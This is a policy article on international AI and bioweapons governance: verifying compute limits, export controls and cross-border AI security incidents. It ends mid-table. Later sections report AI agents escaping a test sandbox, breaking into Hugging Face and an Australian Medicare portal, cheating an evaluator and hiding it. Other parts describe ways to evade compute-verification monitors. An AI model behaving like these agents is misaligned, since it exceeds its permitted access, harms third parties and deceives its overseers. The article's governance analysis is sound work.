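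At the August session, a Dutch diplomat won agreement on a list of subjects for the verification group, modelled on the convention's first article, according to the United Nations transcript. By the end of the month, the delegations had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5 per cent of the text. But the rest included some of the hardest questions, and no state is bound by the agreed parts if the report as a whole fails. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without a deal "the whole process risks imploding".

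The working group opened its last session on 7 December 2026, with five days to finish. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat* reports that António Guterres urged the delegates to reach consensus that week. He also noted that the convention has no permanent body to assess new science, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026). The draft report would create such a body, which may be the most useful result within reach because it could track advances in AI while the argument over verification continues.

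### Screening DNA orders and AI models

Governments can also try to keep the means of making a weapon away from attackers. Many researchers order custom DNA from companies, which can compare each order with a database of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is before shipping it. Many large suppliers do this voluntarily. But screening costs money, so a company that skips it can charge less, and a customer rejected by one supplier can try another in a country with looser rules. Software that looks for known threats may also miss new designs, which AI makes easier to produce.

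AI developers have their own safeguards, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests and monitoring how people use it, but these are far from reliable. In the desk study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6 per cent of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the safeguards. Anthropic blocked the five cases it found, but Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, stresses that the company acted voluntarily and that the law provides no guardrails. Once a developer releases a model for download, users can remove its safeguards altogether.

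Both kinds of control can help even without common international rules. A policy analysis summarised in ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) distinguishes lone attackers from state programmes. Lone attackers have limited time, money and skill, so cutting off information and materials may stop them, and even patchy screening should prevent some attacks.

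Common rules would close many of the gaps, and rules for DNA would not need the consent of all 189 parties. The governments of a few large markets could require their laboratories to buy DNA only from companies that screen orders, which would give foreign suppliers a reason to screen too. The convention already obliges each party to prevent banned activity on its territory, and a government could treat a screening law as part of that duty. AI models are harder to control this way, because one capable model that anyone can download may make every other developer's precautions ineffective.

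None of this would do much to stop a state, which can make its own DNA and run its own models. ScholarPeer's summary concludes that state programmes mostly have to be deterred. Deterrence depends on a reasonable chance of detection, and the convention would need inspectors to provide that.

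## How a limit on AI training could be checked

Inspectors checking a limit on AI training could count chips, which are easier to count than germs. Developers train frontier models on specialised chips that few companies can make and that use a great deal of electricity. A hypothetical agreement could bar anyone in a member state from training a model with more than a set amount of compute (the number of arithmetic operations the chips perform) unless the state first gives notice and admits foreign inspectors.

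Governments already write computing thresholds into law. The European Union puts extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a 1 followed by 25 zeros. But Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that neither the EU, the United States nor Britain had an independent technical way to check the figures that developers report. A regulator with power over a developer may be able to accept unverified figures, but a rival government could not.

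To check that a country is keeping to a limit on AI training, a rival would need to know how many AI chips the country has, where they are and what work they do. It would also need to satisfy itself that no other chips are running at a hidden site. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats declared and undeclared computing as separate problems. This makes sense because even a perfect log of a declared data centre would not show whether chips are running somewhere else.

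### From operations to megawatts

Suppose the limit is 10²⁷ operations. A chip that can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, about the speed of Nvidia's H100, typically delivers perhaps 40 per cent of that in a real training run. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so each chip contributes

10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3.1 × 10²¹ operations.

A run of 10²⁷ operations in 90 days therefore needs about 320,000 chips. At 1.4 kilowatts each, including a share of the cooling, they draw about 450 megawatts (MW), roughly half the output of a large nuclear reactor. A run of 10²⁵ operations in the same time needs a hundredth of the chips and power.

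The agreement's limit applies to total operations, so a developer can't make a large run legal by slowing it down. But a slower run needs fewer chips and less power, which makes it easier to hide.

| Size of run | In 90 days | In one year | In three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ operations | 320,000 chips, 450 MW | 79,000 chips, 111 MW | 26,000 chips, 37 MW |
| 10²⁵ operations | 3,200 chips, 4.5 MW | 790 chips, 1.1 MW | 260 chips, 0.4 MW |

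Newer chips do more work per watt, which shrinks every figure in the table.

### What a satellite can see

Satellites can reliably detect data centres above about 10 MW, mainly because of their cooling, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). A 10 MW site fits into a building of about 2,000 square metres but needs cooling towers that usually serve much larger buildings. A 1 MW site can use ordinary air-cooled chillers, like those on a hospital or supermarket, and a 100 kW site fits in a shipping container. The 10 MW figure comes from a single open study, in which a classifier found every site above that size and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites.

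A site just under 10 MW holds about 7,000 of the chips assumed here. A single site of this size would take 11 years to reach 10²⁷ operations, which is too slow to threaten the higher limit. It would reach 10²⁵ in only about 40 days, so it could break the lower limit several times a year.

A cheat could also divide the 450 MW run among some 50 small sites. Chips in a training run normally exchange updates constantly over very fast links, which is why developers put them in one place. Ansari describes newer methods that need much less communication. Start-ups have used them to train models of up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) across continents, and in one project the sites synchronised only once every 38 minutes. These models are small by frontier standards, and nobody has shown that the methods work as well at the largest scale. Fifty sites would also require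 more builders, technicians and electricity contracts, so more people might reveal the run.

A determined government could also hide larger sites, for example by disguising the cooling. Koopmanschap and Barten think concealing a site with 100,000 chips would be difficult, but they do not rule it out. Satellites are a useful first filter for checking a limit of 10²⁷ but nearly useless for a limit of 10²⁵, where the verifier has to start from the chips.

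### Counting the chips

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also recommend tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centres. The supply chain depends on unusually few companies. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced AI processors, three firms make the fast memory they need, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the most advanced machines for printing the circuits. Inspectors at a few factories could record each new chip in a registry, and owners would report every later sale or move. Scher and Thiergart think governments could set up this registry within a year.

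The chips that already exist are a bigger problem. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but it located the sites of only about 15 per cent. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work would trace many of the rest but leave about a million unaccounted for, more than three times as many as a training run of 10²⁷ operations needs.

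Inspectors can check registered chips by sampling. If a country had registered 5 million chips and secretly moved 320,000 of them to an undeclared site, inspectors who asked to see 46 chips chosen at random would have a 95 per cent chance of picking at least one that was missing. If the country had moved only 3,200, they would need to ask for about 4,700 for the same chance. Sampling can't find chips that were never registered.

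Inspectors who check chips in person can be deceived. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men connected with the server maker Super Micro over an alleged scheme to smuggle chips to China. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes the alleged use of dummy servers with the right labels and serial-number stickers, and a defendant who allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Inspectors should therefore check who is showing them round and test that the machines work. Video inspections are cheaper but easier to fake, now that AI can generate a convincing live feed. Inspectors can make faking harder by asking staff to do something unexpected, such as hold up a code or open a particular rack.

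Avellar and Grunewald also suggest having owners send chips to inspectors. The owner of a randomly chosen chip would have 24 to 48 hours to send it to a nearby American embassy or trade office, which would check it and return it. The short deadline would make it hard for an owner who had moved the chip to another country to bring it back in time. Data centres already replace broken chips, so the disruption would be small. The proposal is designed to enforce US export controls, and a treaty would need a more neutral inspection site.

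A server can also estimate a chip's location from how quickly the chip replies to a message. The server, which is at a known place, sends the message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server measures the delay. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that arrives 10 milliseconds after the message was sent must come from within 1,000 kilometres of the server. A cheat can delay the reply, or use an unusually fast cable to fool a server that assumes ordinary internet speeds. A cheat who extracts the secret key can have a different device answer from the approved location. Researchers have built a simple version for the H100, and Nvidia is developing its own. The method only works on chips that are installed and online, so it can't locate chips that disappear in transit.

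Checking a limit on AI training gets harder as chips spread to more owners. *The Closing Window* (2026) recommends that governments limit direct sales to small buyers and encourage those buyers to rent computing from large data centres instead. This would make the chips far easier to track, but it would also make researchers and small companies more dependent on a few cloud providers, a drawback that governments should take into account.

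### Checking the work

Verifiers would have to know where the chips are and also do something like an audit of their use, because the same chips can train a forbidden model or run permitted ones for customers. The operator of a declared site with 400,000 chips would have to account for the roughly 1.2 × 10²⁷ operations the site can perform in 90 days. If the audit is accurate to within 1 per cent, up to about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations could go unexplained. That is enough for an entire illegal run if the limit is 10²⁵, but only about 1 per cent of a limit of 10²⁷.

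The table sets out the main methods, mostly as Baker and colleagues and Scher and Thiergart describe them.

| Method | What it can detect | How it can fail | Available today? | Secrets at risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Missing chips | Old chips, false entries | Not yet, but quick to set up | Who owns how many chips |
| On-site inspection | Missing or idle chips, undeclared equipment | Fake servers, sites nobody declared | Yes | Layout of the site, its customers |
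| Security features in chips | A false location or false account of the work | Stolen keys, back doors | Partly, but not against a hostile state | Few if they work, models and code if they don't |
| Network taps | Data traffic that does not fit the declared work | Tampering, training with little communication | No | Data passing between chips |
| Power sensors | Activity that does not fit the declared work | Disguised or corrupted signals | In experiments | When and how hard the chips work |
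| Re-running samples | False accounts of declared work | Work left out of the account | No shared site exists | Model, data and code |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Anything that staff know | Loyal or frightened staff | Yes | Whatever staff reveal |
| National intelligence | Hidden sites, purchases and orders | Deception, evidence too sensitive to share | Yes | Potentially anything |

Re-running samples of the training is the closest equivalent to a financial audit. During training, the operator regularly saves a copy of the model. The verifier picks two successive copies at random, starts from the earlier one and repeats the declared work with the declared data and code. If the result does not match the later copy, the operator's declaration is false. Small rounding differences between runs complicate the comparison, and an operator might design data or code to fool the check. The larger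 obstacle is that the re-running needs a computing cluster that both sides trust not to leak the model, and nobody has built one.

A network tap sits on the cables between chips and can either compare the traffic with the declared work or limit the traffic. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. Such a group can still exchange text with users but can't efficiently join a large training run. The limit is attractive because it requires no access to anyone's code. It would be less effective against training methods in which chips rarely communicate.

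Security features built into chips could verify the most while revealing the least, since they would report only whether the work was allowed. Many recent chips already have some of these features, but manufacturers designed them to protect customers' data from other customers and hackers, not to resist a government that can tamper with the chip in a laboratory. A proper on-chip meter might take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to reach enough of the world's chips. Ansari reviewed 20 hardware mechanisms and found that the ones a treaty most needs, including such meters, are the least mature. Scher and Thiergart describe a quicker option, enclosing each existing chip in a tamper-proof case with a separate secure processor, which might take two to three years in all.

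Some designs also let an outside authority switch chips off. Importing countries have good reason to resist this, because whoever controls the switch, most likely the United States, would gain power over their economies. One proposal would require several governments to approve each shutdown, but nobody has worked out the details.

### A probe on the power cable

Power sensors have advanced most in 2026. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a probe around the supply cable of one Nvidia chip and recorded 23.4 hours of current. Earlier systems had learned from labelled examples of training, and some missed more than half the instances of a disguised kind of training they had not seen. Kimpson's detector learned only the current patterns of the declared work, in this case idling and answering queries, and flagged anything else.

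The detector flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second stretches that contained hidden training, under five disguises. It also caught all 188 episodes in which training alternated with declared work, after a median of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. That is a good result for one chip, but at the same rate 320,000 probes would produce about 36,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors would have to ignore isolated alarms and look for the thousands of simultaneous alarms that a large training run should cause.

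The detector's weak point is the recording of permitted work it learns from. The verifier has to make this recording on the operator's own hardware, and the operator can secretly train during the session. When Kimpson added 18 stretches of training, totaling 90 seconds, to the 340 stretches used to set the alarm threshold, the detector completely missed one kind of hidden training and raised no alarm on permitted work. Testing the detector with known training did not expose the fault, because it still caught undisguised training. Inspectors would need to control the software while they record, which makes a sensor outside the machine less appealing.

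A single power meter for a whole building would be cheaper than thousands of probes. Training proceeds in regular steps, and in the simulations in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) this makes the power supply fluctuate at a regular frequency, which does not happen when the chips are only used to answer queries. The signal disappears if the building's electrical equipment happens to filter out that frequency, and an operator could presumably install such a filter on purpose.

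Since most of these tools are unfinished, inspectors who want certainty now would have to rely on access and, as a last resort, on having chips shut down. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty written by researchers, would require operators to shut down any chips whose use inspectors can't verify, and inspectors would keep checking that they stay off. This would work technically, but it would be very expensive for countries that depend on those chips for ordinary business, so they would agree to it only if they were badly frightened.

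### People who know

A secret training run of 10²⁷ operations would involve many people, any of whom could report it. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, points to the American financial regulator, which gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A treaty could also offer asylum to the whistleblower's family, which would matter more than money in a country that imprisons informants. Inspectors could also interview engineers and compare their answers.

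These methods need no new technology, and Baker and colleagues consider them the most readily available. How well they work depends on how many people know about a project and how loyal those people are. A project with 3,200 chips might employ a few dozen carefully chosen people, and a well-run security service may keep them quiet for years.

Intelligence agencies can look for hidden projects without anyone's consent, using intercepted messages, informants or records of large purchases. But they may be unable to show their evidence without revealing how they got it, so third countries have to take an accusation on trust. Cold War arms treaties dealt with part of this problem by forbidding each side to interfere with the other's satellites. An AI treaty could copy that rule.

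### How nuclear and chemical cheats were caught

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear agency, account for nuclear material in the states they inspect. They report to a board of 35 countries, which can refer a violation to the Security Council. Before the 1991 Gulf War, they concentrated on Iraq's declared facilities and missed its secret weapons programme. The agency later began to assess everything it knew about a country, rather than only whether its declared nuclear material added up. In Iran's case, an exiled opposition group gave the first public warning in 2002, and inspectors then confirmed violations (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024, *Governing dual-use technologies*).

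The United States and the Soviet Union used their own officials to inspect each other. Under START I, a 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, they counted missiles and warheads, made short-notice visits and kept inspectors at certain sites around the clock. The system depended on both governments wanting it to continue. Russia stopped inspections under the successor treaty in August 2022 and suspended its participation six months later, citing Western support for Ukraine.

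The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its inspectors the strongest right of entry. Any member can demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member state at about 12 hours' notice, and the accused government can't refuse. Only a three-quarters majority of the 41-member executive council can stop it. No member has used this right, perhaps because a failed search would embarrass the accuser and invite retaliation. Inspectors found that Syria kept using chemical weapons after it joined in 2013, but enforcement failed. The other members suspended some of Syria's rights in 2021, while Russia protected it in the Security Council.

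AI inspectors would have some advantages over these predecessors, because chips come from fewer factories than chemicals do and each chip can carry its own identifier. But a chip looks the same after a forbidden training run as it did before, whereas uranium enrichment leaves traces that a laboratory can find on a swab years later. The trained model is a file that someone can copy onto a few disks and carry away. Checks therefore have to happen while the chips are running, or rely on records that nobody could alter afterwards.

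The cases of Iran and Iraq also suggest that an inspection agency should keep some of its budget for informants and visits to undeclared sites. If it spent everything on declared data centres, it would probably audit honest states well but miss violations elsewhere. The biological weapons treaty is an even clearer warning, since it has no inspectors and it took two defectors to reveal the Soviet programme.

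### Export controls as a substitute

Without a treaty, the closest thing to a limit on AI training is a limit on who can buy the chips. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales to China of the most advanced chips and the equipment for making them. These controls are national law, but a multilateral body for export controls already exists. Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, founded in 1996, meet each year in Vienna to agree on lists of weapons and dual-use technologies to control. Each member decides how to apply the lists, and nobody inspects the results.

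Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement make every decision by consensus. Russia is a member and has used this to hold up changes to the export control lists, and the others have no procedure for expelling it. Governments that want faster action have therefore made separate arrangements outside the group. China is not a member, so the group also could not host an agreement between the two leading AI powers.

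Smugglers have got many chips past the controls. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?*, published by a Georgetown University research centre in October 2026, gives an estimate of more than 450,000 advanced AI chips smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. If all of them were as fast as an H100 and were in one place, they could complete a run of 10²⁷ operations in about two months. Many are probably scattered among different buyers. Even so, smugglers have moved enough chips to matter under the higher limit, despite the efforts of the country that controls the technology.

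There is little enforcement for the amount of trade. The US export agency has few staff and outdated technology. A company that sells chips to a distributor is generally not responsible for where they end up unless it knew, or had reason to suspect, that the buyer would divert them. US officials have reportedly found gaps in Nvidia's own checks, according to *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* (Dent, 2026). The Chip Security Act, a bill that would require location verification for exported AI chips, passed a US House committee unanimously in March 2026.

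China has also required companies since 2020 to get a government licence to export content-recommendation algorithms, and in October 2026 it drafted controls on more AI technologies. The existing rules cover transfers abroad through trade, investment or technical cooperation. They are even harder to enforce than the American limits on chips, because an algorithm or a model can leave the country over the internet.

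A treaty would have to limit what each government trains at home, which neither government's controls do. Avellar and Grunewald argue that export enforcement could still serve as a trial for treaty verification, and they are right about the tools, since registries, location checks and inspections work in much the same way for both. But the controls also make a future treaty harder to verify. Smuggled chips drop out of the records that a registry would start from, and each new restriction gives China another reason to build factories that foreign inspectors have never seen.

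### When better algorithms shrink the run

The most serious objection to any fixed limit is that developers keep finding ways to train an equally capable model with less compute. If the compute required fell by two-thirds each year, a model that needs 10²⁷ operations and a 450 MW site today would need less than 10 MW in about three and a half years, and satellites could no longer reliably find the site. A treaty limit set today would also no longer cover the models that governments were worried about.

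Governments could lower the limit over time, but a lower limit is harder to verify. Proposals for a ban set it between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ operations. At 10²⁴ operations, a 90-day run takes about 320 chips, and the draft treaty that uses this limit would require monitoring of clusters as small as 16 H100s. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to fail well before the tracking of new chips does. Governments should therefore register chips early, while the sites are still large enough to find.

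Governments could also restrict the research itself. Scher lists 28 ways to check compliance, from reviewing code to sting operations. Enforcement would be difficult because about half of the innovations behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 came from experiments that needed fewer than eight H100 chips, and no known method could find every cluster of that size. Scher replies that ideas that work in small experiments often fail in large ones, so researchers eventually need a bigger, more visible test. Perhaps only tens of thousands of people are able to advance the frontier of AI, and most would probably obey a law.

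That reply is reasonable for now, but it depends on humans doing the research. AI already does a growing share of it, and a copy of a model has no colleagues who might report it. The restrictions would also be extremely intrusive. Monitoring software on researchers' computers and approval of papers before publication would be hard to accept even for someone who fears AI, and a government could easily use them against its critics.

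More hardware has a similar effect to better algorithms. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models two rival countries that pause frontier development while their stocks of chips continue to grow. One country starts six months behind. If it cheats on the first day, it needs 12 months to reach the frozen frontier. If it cheats after two years, its larger stock of chips cuts this to less than six months. The other country then has less time to notice and respond, so it has to pay for closer monitoring. In Gan's main example, the agreement stops being worth that cost after 18.9 months. Halving the price of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, but if the price doubles, the two countries never agree.

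These numbers depend on assumed costs and benefits, so month 18.9 is too uncertain a date to plan a treaty around. The mechanism is more convincing than the dates. The earlier example of Arden and Belmont showed the importance of catching a cheat in time, and growing stocks of chips shorten the time available. An agreement meant to last would therefore need to slow the growth in chips or schedule stricter inspections from the start. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, only two include a cap on chip production.

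### Risk after training

Another objection is that much of the danger arises after the large training run is over. Developers can fine-tune a finished model, or train it a little further for a particular purpose, usually with less than 1 per cent of the original compute. If the original training took 10²⁷ operations, fine-tuning would usually take fewer than 10²⁵, which a small hidden site could manage. A model also gives better answers when it has more compute to work through a problem, which requires no further training. A developer can also train a large model, keep it private and use its answers to teach a smaller one that stays below the limit.

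A duty to give notice deals with that last trick fairly well, because the large model would have to go through inspection whether or not the developer released it. Fine-tuning is harder to check. The draft treaty sets a separate limit of 10²³ operations for it, but about 30 chips can do that much in 90 days, and no inspector could find every group of chips that small. Power sensors may not help much either. Kimpson tested them on fairly conventional training, but reinforcement learning is now a common way to improve a finished model, and during it the chips spend much of their time generating answers, as they do when serving customers.

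Attaching duties to the model is more realistic than counting every later operation. Notice of a training run above 10²⁷ operations could oblige the developer to let outsiders test the model before release, to test it again after significant changes and to keep its files inside a guarded data centre. Baker and colleagues discuss how a verifier might confirm that the tested model is the one in use without seeing its contents. Scher and Thiergart caution that the tests are still immature, so a verified result may not prove that a model is safe. If the developer publishes the files for anyone to download, no inspector can oversee what people do with them, so the agreement would also have to cover the decision to publish.

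## AI security incidents that cross borders, and the US–China channel

Developers can have accidents even if they obey every limit on training. In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke into the systems of another company and of a foreign government. The same year, models at OpenAI and Anthropic found weaknesses in cryptography used worldwide. No international agreement required anyone to tell a foreign government about the break-ins or the weaknesses.

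### A test that reached another company

Between May and July 2026, OpenAI was training and testing AI agents on hacking tasks. Some of the agents escaped their closed environment and broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for developers around the world. No person directed the individual steps. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, the breach is the most severe case of its kind the company has found, and it mostly involved a model kept for internal research.

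*How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that Hugging Face told local police about the attack before it knew where the attack came from. Hugging Face disclosed the attack publicly on 16 July, and OpenAI disclosed its own part on 21 July. OpenAI's fuller account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), came out on 26 August, together with an investigation by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models.

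It is unclear whether any law gave OpenAI a deadline for reporting the incident. Since January 2026 California has required large AI developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or to the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The definition includes a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, but only if this materially raises the risk of a catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI has also signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which says a developer should tell the regulator about a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved. But the EU's duties apply to models on the European market, and this model was for internal use. Neither the California law nor the EU code obliges the developer to tell the victim.

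Ordinary data-breach laws don't help much. They mostly require the organisation that suffered the breach to report it, because legislators did not expect intruders to come forward. But when the intruder is a company's AI agent, the company often has the best records of what happened and no wish to do harm, so it makes sense to require it to report too.

Clément Delangue, who heads Hugging Face, told the UN Security Council in September that his team had tried to defend itself with closed American models, but their safeguards blocked the work. The team used an open Chinese model instead (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). The attack came from American models, and neither government arranged for the Chinese model to help stop it.

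### Ninety-seven days in Australia

In June an OpenAI research team asked an agent to look into public spending on medicine. Without permission, the agent entered a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It read public and non-public files and wrote other files to an internal server, according to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026). Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor" because the files held aggregated statistics and no individual's medical data (Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026)).

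The delay in reporting the breach caused more anger than the damage. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) traces the delay through almost 100 pages of emails and messages that the government gave to parliament. The breach happened on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August, during a review of billions of agent runs, but did not write to Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, until 10 September. The email went to an address for tip-offs from the public, where staff found it about 36 hours later in a daily sweep. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September and told the national cyber security centre. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's office heard on 19 September, and he told the public on 24 September.

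Of these 97 days, about 54 passed before OpenAI recorded the breach, another 29 before it wrote to Australia, another 9 before the news reached Albanese's office and another 5 before the public heard. If the law had required OpenAI to report within 72 hours of recording the breach, Australia would have known on about 15 August, still 57 days after the event. A company can't report an intrusion it hasn't noticed, so a duty to report needs to come with a duty to monitor.

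Albanese complained to OpenAI's Sam Altman about the delay and about how the company had reported its own break-in, which was in effect through a bug report. The Australian government was not well prepared either. The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by the prime minister's department (PM&C), found that the government's procedures work for malicious attacks but were not designed for an event like this.

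The review recommends that Australia "consider" mandatory, time-bound reporting of AI safety incidents, which suggests that OpenAI broke no existing duty to report. The headline of The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026) overstates this recommendation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), the government accepted all 18 recommendations, which also include options for a criminal offence of failing to prevent such incidents. The government plans to legislate on AI safety in 2027.

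### Weaknesses in shared cryptography

In the cryptography case, which involved no break-in, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI were testing unreleased models when they separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In a joint statement of 5 December, the companies say that they "promptly" told the US government and have since consulted it closely on what to disclose and when (Anthropic and OpenAI, 2026). They mention no other government in the statement. They are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries, so outsiders cannot check how prompt they were.

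The American agencies made the matter public on 2 December and said the findings posed no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026). The National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. These newer methods use different mathematics and do not share the weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI have brought their own switch forward by several years, to the first half of 2027.

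No rule seems to have covered AI security incidents that cross borders. Since September 2026, the EU has required manufacturers to report vulnerabilities in their products within 24 hours, but only if attackers are already exploiting them. China has required makers of network products since 2021 to report flaws to a ministry within two days, and it restricts what people who find flaws can tell foreigners. In both the US and China, the leading AI powers, the home government tends to hear of flaws first.

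There are good reasons to limit who is told. A warning to 190 governments would soon leak, and even a vague one would help attackers work out where to look. But the US agencies that were told include the NSA, which breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones. A bank regulator in Brazil or Kenya has to trust that the NSA's advice is complete. The advice was public and useful, which partly addresses this concern, and a foreign government can follow it without knowing the details.

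### What the UN panel found

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which may assess risks but not recommend policies, published its first thematic brief on 21 September, about the Hugging Face breach. *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* draws on disclosures by OpenAI and Hugging Face, METR's investigation and wider research. According to the brief, the agents communicated across test runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it.

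The Panel's main finding is that a real system had a misaligned goal (one that conflicts with what people intended), the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The Panel also found that OpenAI had overlooked basic cybersecurity, and that current training methods can produce agents that pursue goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal it.

The brief's warnings go further than the evidence from one summer. It defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. The Panel warns that stopping these agents does not guarantee that people will be able to stop more capable ones, especially if those can understand the safeguards and plan around them. It also warns that a local failure could spread across borders, so AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security. The accompanying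 press release, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), adds the judgement that the traditional model of safeguarding "is unravelling". The brief gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control.

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) object in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that the Panel treats a company's failure of oversight as a technical mystery and neglects ordinary corporate liability. They are right that a firm that tests hacking agents is accountable for where they go. But the Panel does acknowledge the neglected security, and liability would not explain why the agents hid what they were doing. Under either explanation, other governments need the facts quickly. The Panel's most useful observation for them may be that no single company or country sees enough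 incidents to spot every pattern.

### Channels built for attacks

States already have ways to discuss cyber incidents. In 2015, experts from 20 governments agreed on 11 voluntary norms of state conduct in cyberspace, and the UN General Assembly called on all states to follow them. Under these norms, for example, states should not knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful cyber acts, and should respond to requests for help when malicious cyber activity hits another state's critical infrastructure.

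An accident at a company fits these norms badly. The US government presumably did not know in June that the agent was in the Medicare portal, so it did not knowingly allow the incident. It is also debatable whether an act can be "malicious" if nobody intended it. Two less well-known norms fit better. Under one, states should consider all the relevant information before they blame anyone for an incident, which is good advice when the cause may be a test that got out of control. The other encourages responsible reporting of vulnerabilities and sharing of remedies, and it clearly applies to the cryptography findings.

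The UN also keeps a directory of contact points, open since May 2024, in which more than 100 states have listed a diplomat, a technical official or both. A government that sees something alarming can look up whom to call. The directory isn't limited to deliberate attacks, so governments can also use it for accidents. It would have made little difference to Australia, an American ally that knows whom to call in Washington, but a small state without such ties would gain more. The directory doesn't list companies, however, and the official who answers may know less than the caller.

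A UN working group on cyber security ended in July 2025 by agreeing on a permanent successor, the Global Mechanism. It has a yearly plenary, two thematic groups and a review conference every five years, and it decides by consensus. It is too slow to deal with an incident under way, but states could use it to negotiate a norm on AI accidents. Such a norm would fit its focus on how states behave, because a state could promise to pass on what its companies report.

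Contact between national computer emergency response teams is the least diplomatic channel and the one best suited to accidents. Most countries have such a team, and the teams exchange technical details such as the addresses an intrusion came from. Hundreds of them, along with company teams, belong to the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), founded in 1990. Their engineers can work on fixing a vulnerability without settling whether anyone created it deliberately. Politics can still interfere, as when FIRST suspended its Russian and Belarusian members in 2022. Technical contact also does not guarantee that ministers hear about an incident, and in Australia the news took nine days to get from a mailbox to the prime minister's office.

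In *Forging Global Cooperation on AI Risks*, Rice and Lindsey Curtet (2025) argue that governments should adapt their existing cyber rules before inventing new ones. They want clear platforms for reporting AI breaches, and some mandatory reporting. Their study covers people who use AI to do harm, not malfunctions. That scope was reasonable in February 2025, but it excludes both of OpenAI's breaches.

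### What Washington and Beijing have put in writing

The United States and China held their first intergovernmental talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima, and both governments recorded in their written accounts of the meeting that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither government set out how it would apply this principle or how the other could check that it was doing so.

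In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States had proposed that it and China notify each other of AI incidents related to national security. President Trump had just denounced global control of AI at the UN. China's commerce ministry said the two countries had held their first dialogue on AI, which overlooks the Geneva meeting unless the ministry meant the first with this administration. On the morning of the summit in Washington, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Department of Justice).

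Two days later both governments announced a channel for AI-related incidents, though they had not yet settled what counts as one. They also planned an AI dialogue for November and agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Kelly, Mishra and Murphy note in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. The White House did announce that the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

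Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account repeated that AI should stay under human control, according to Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) notes that no written statement after the talks mentioned this agreement.

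| Meeting | In writing | Only said |
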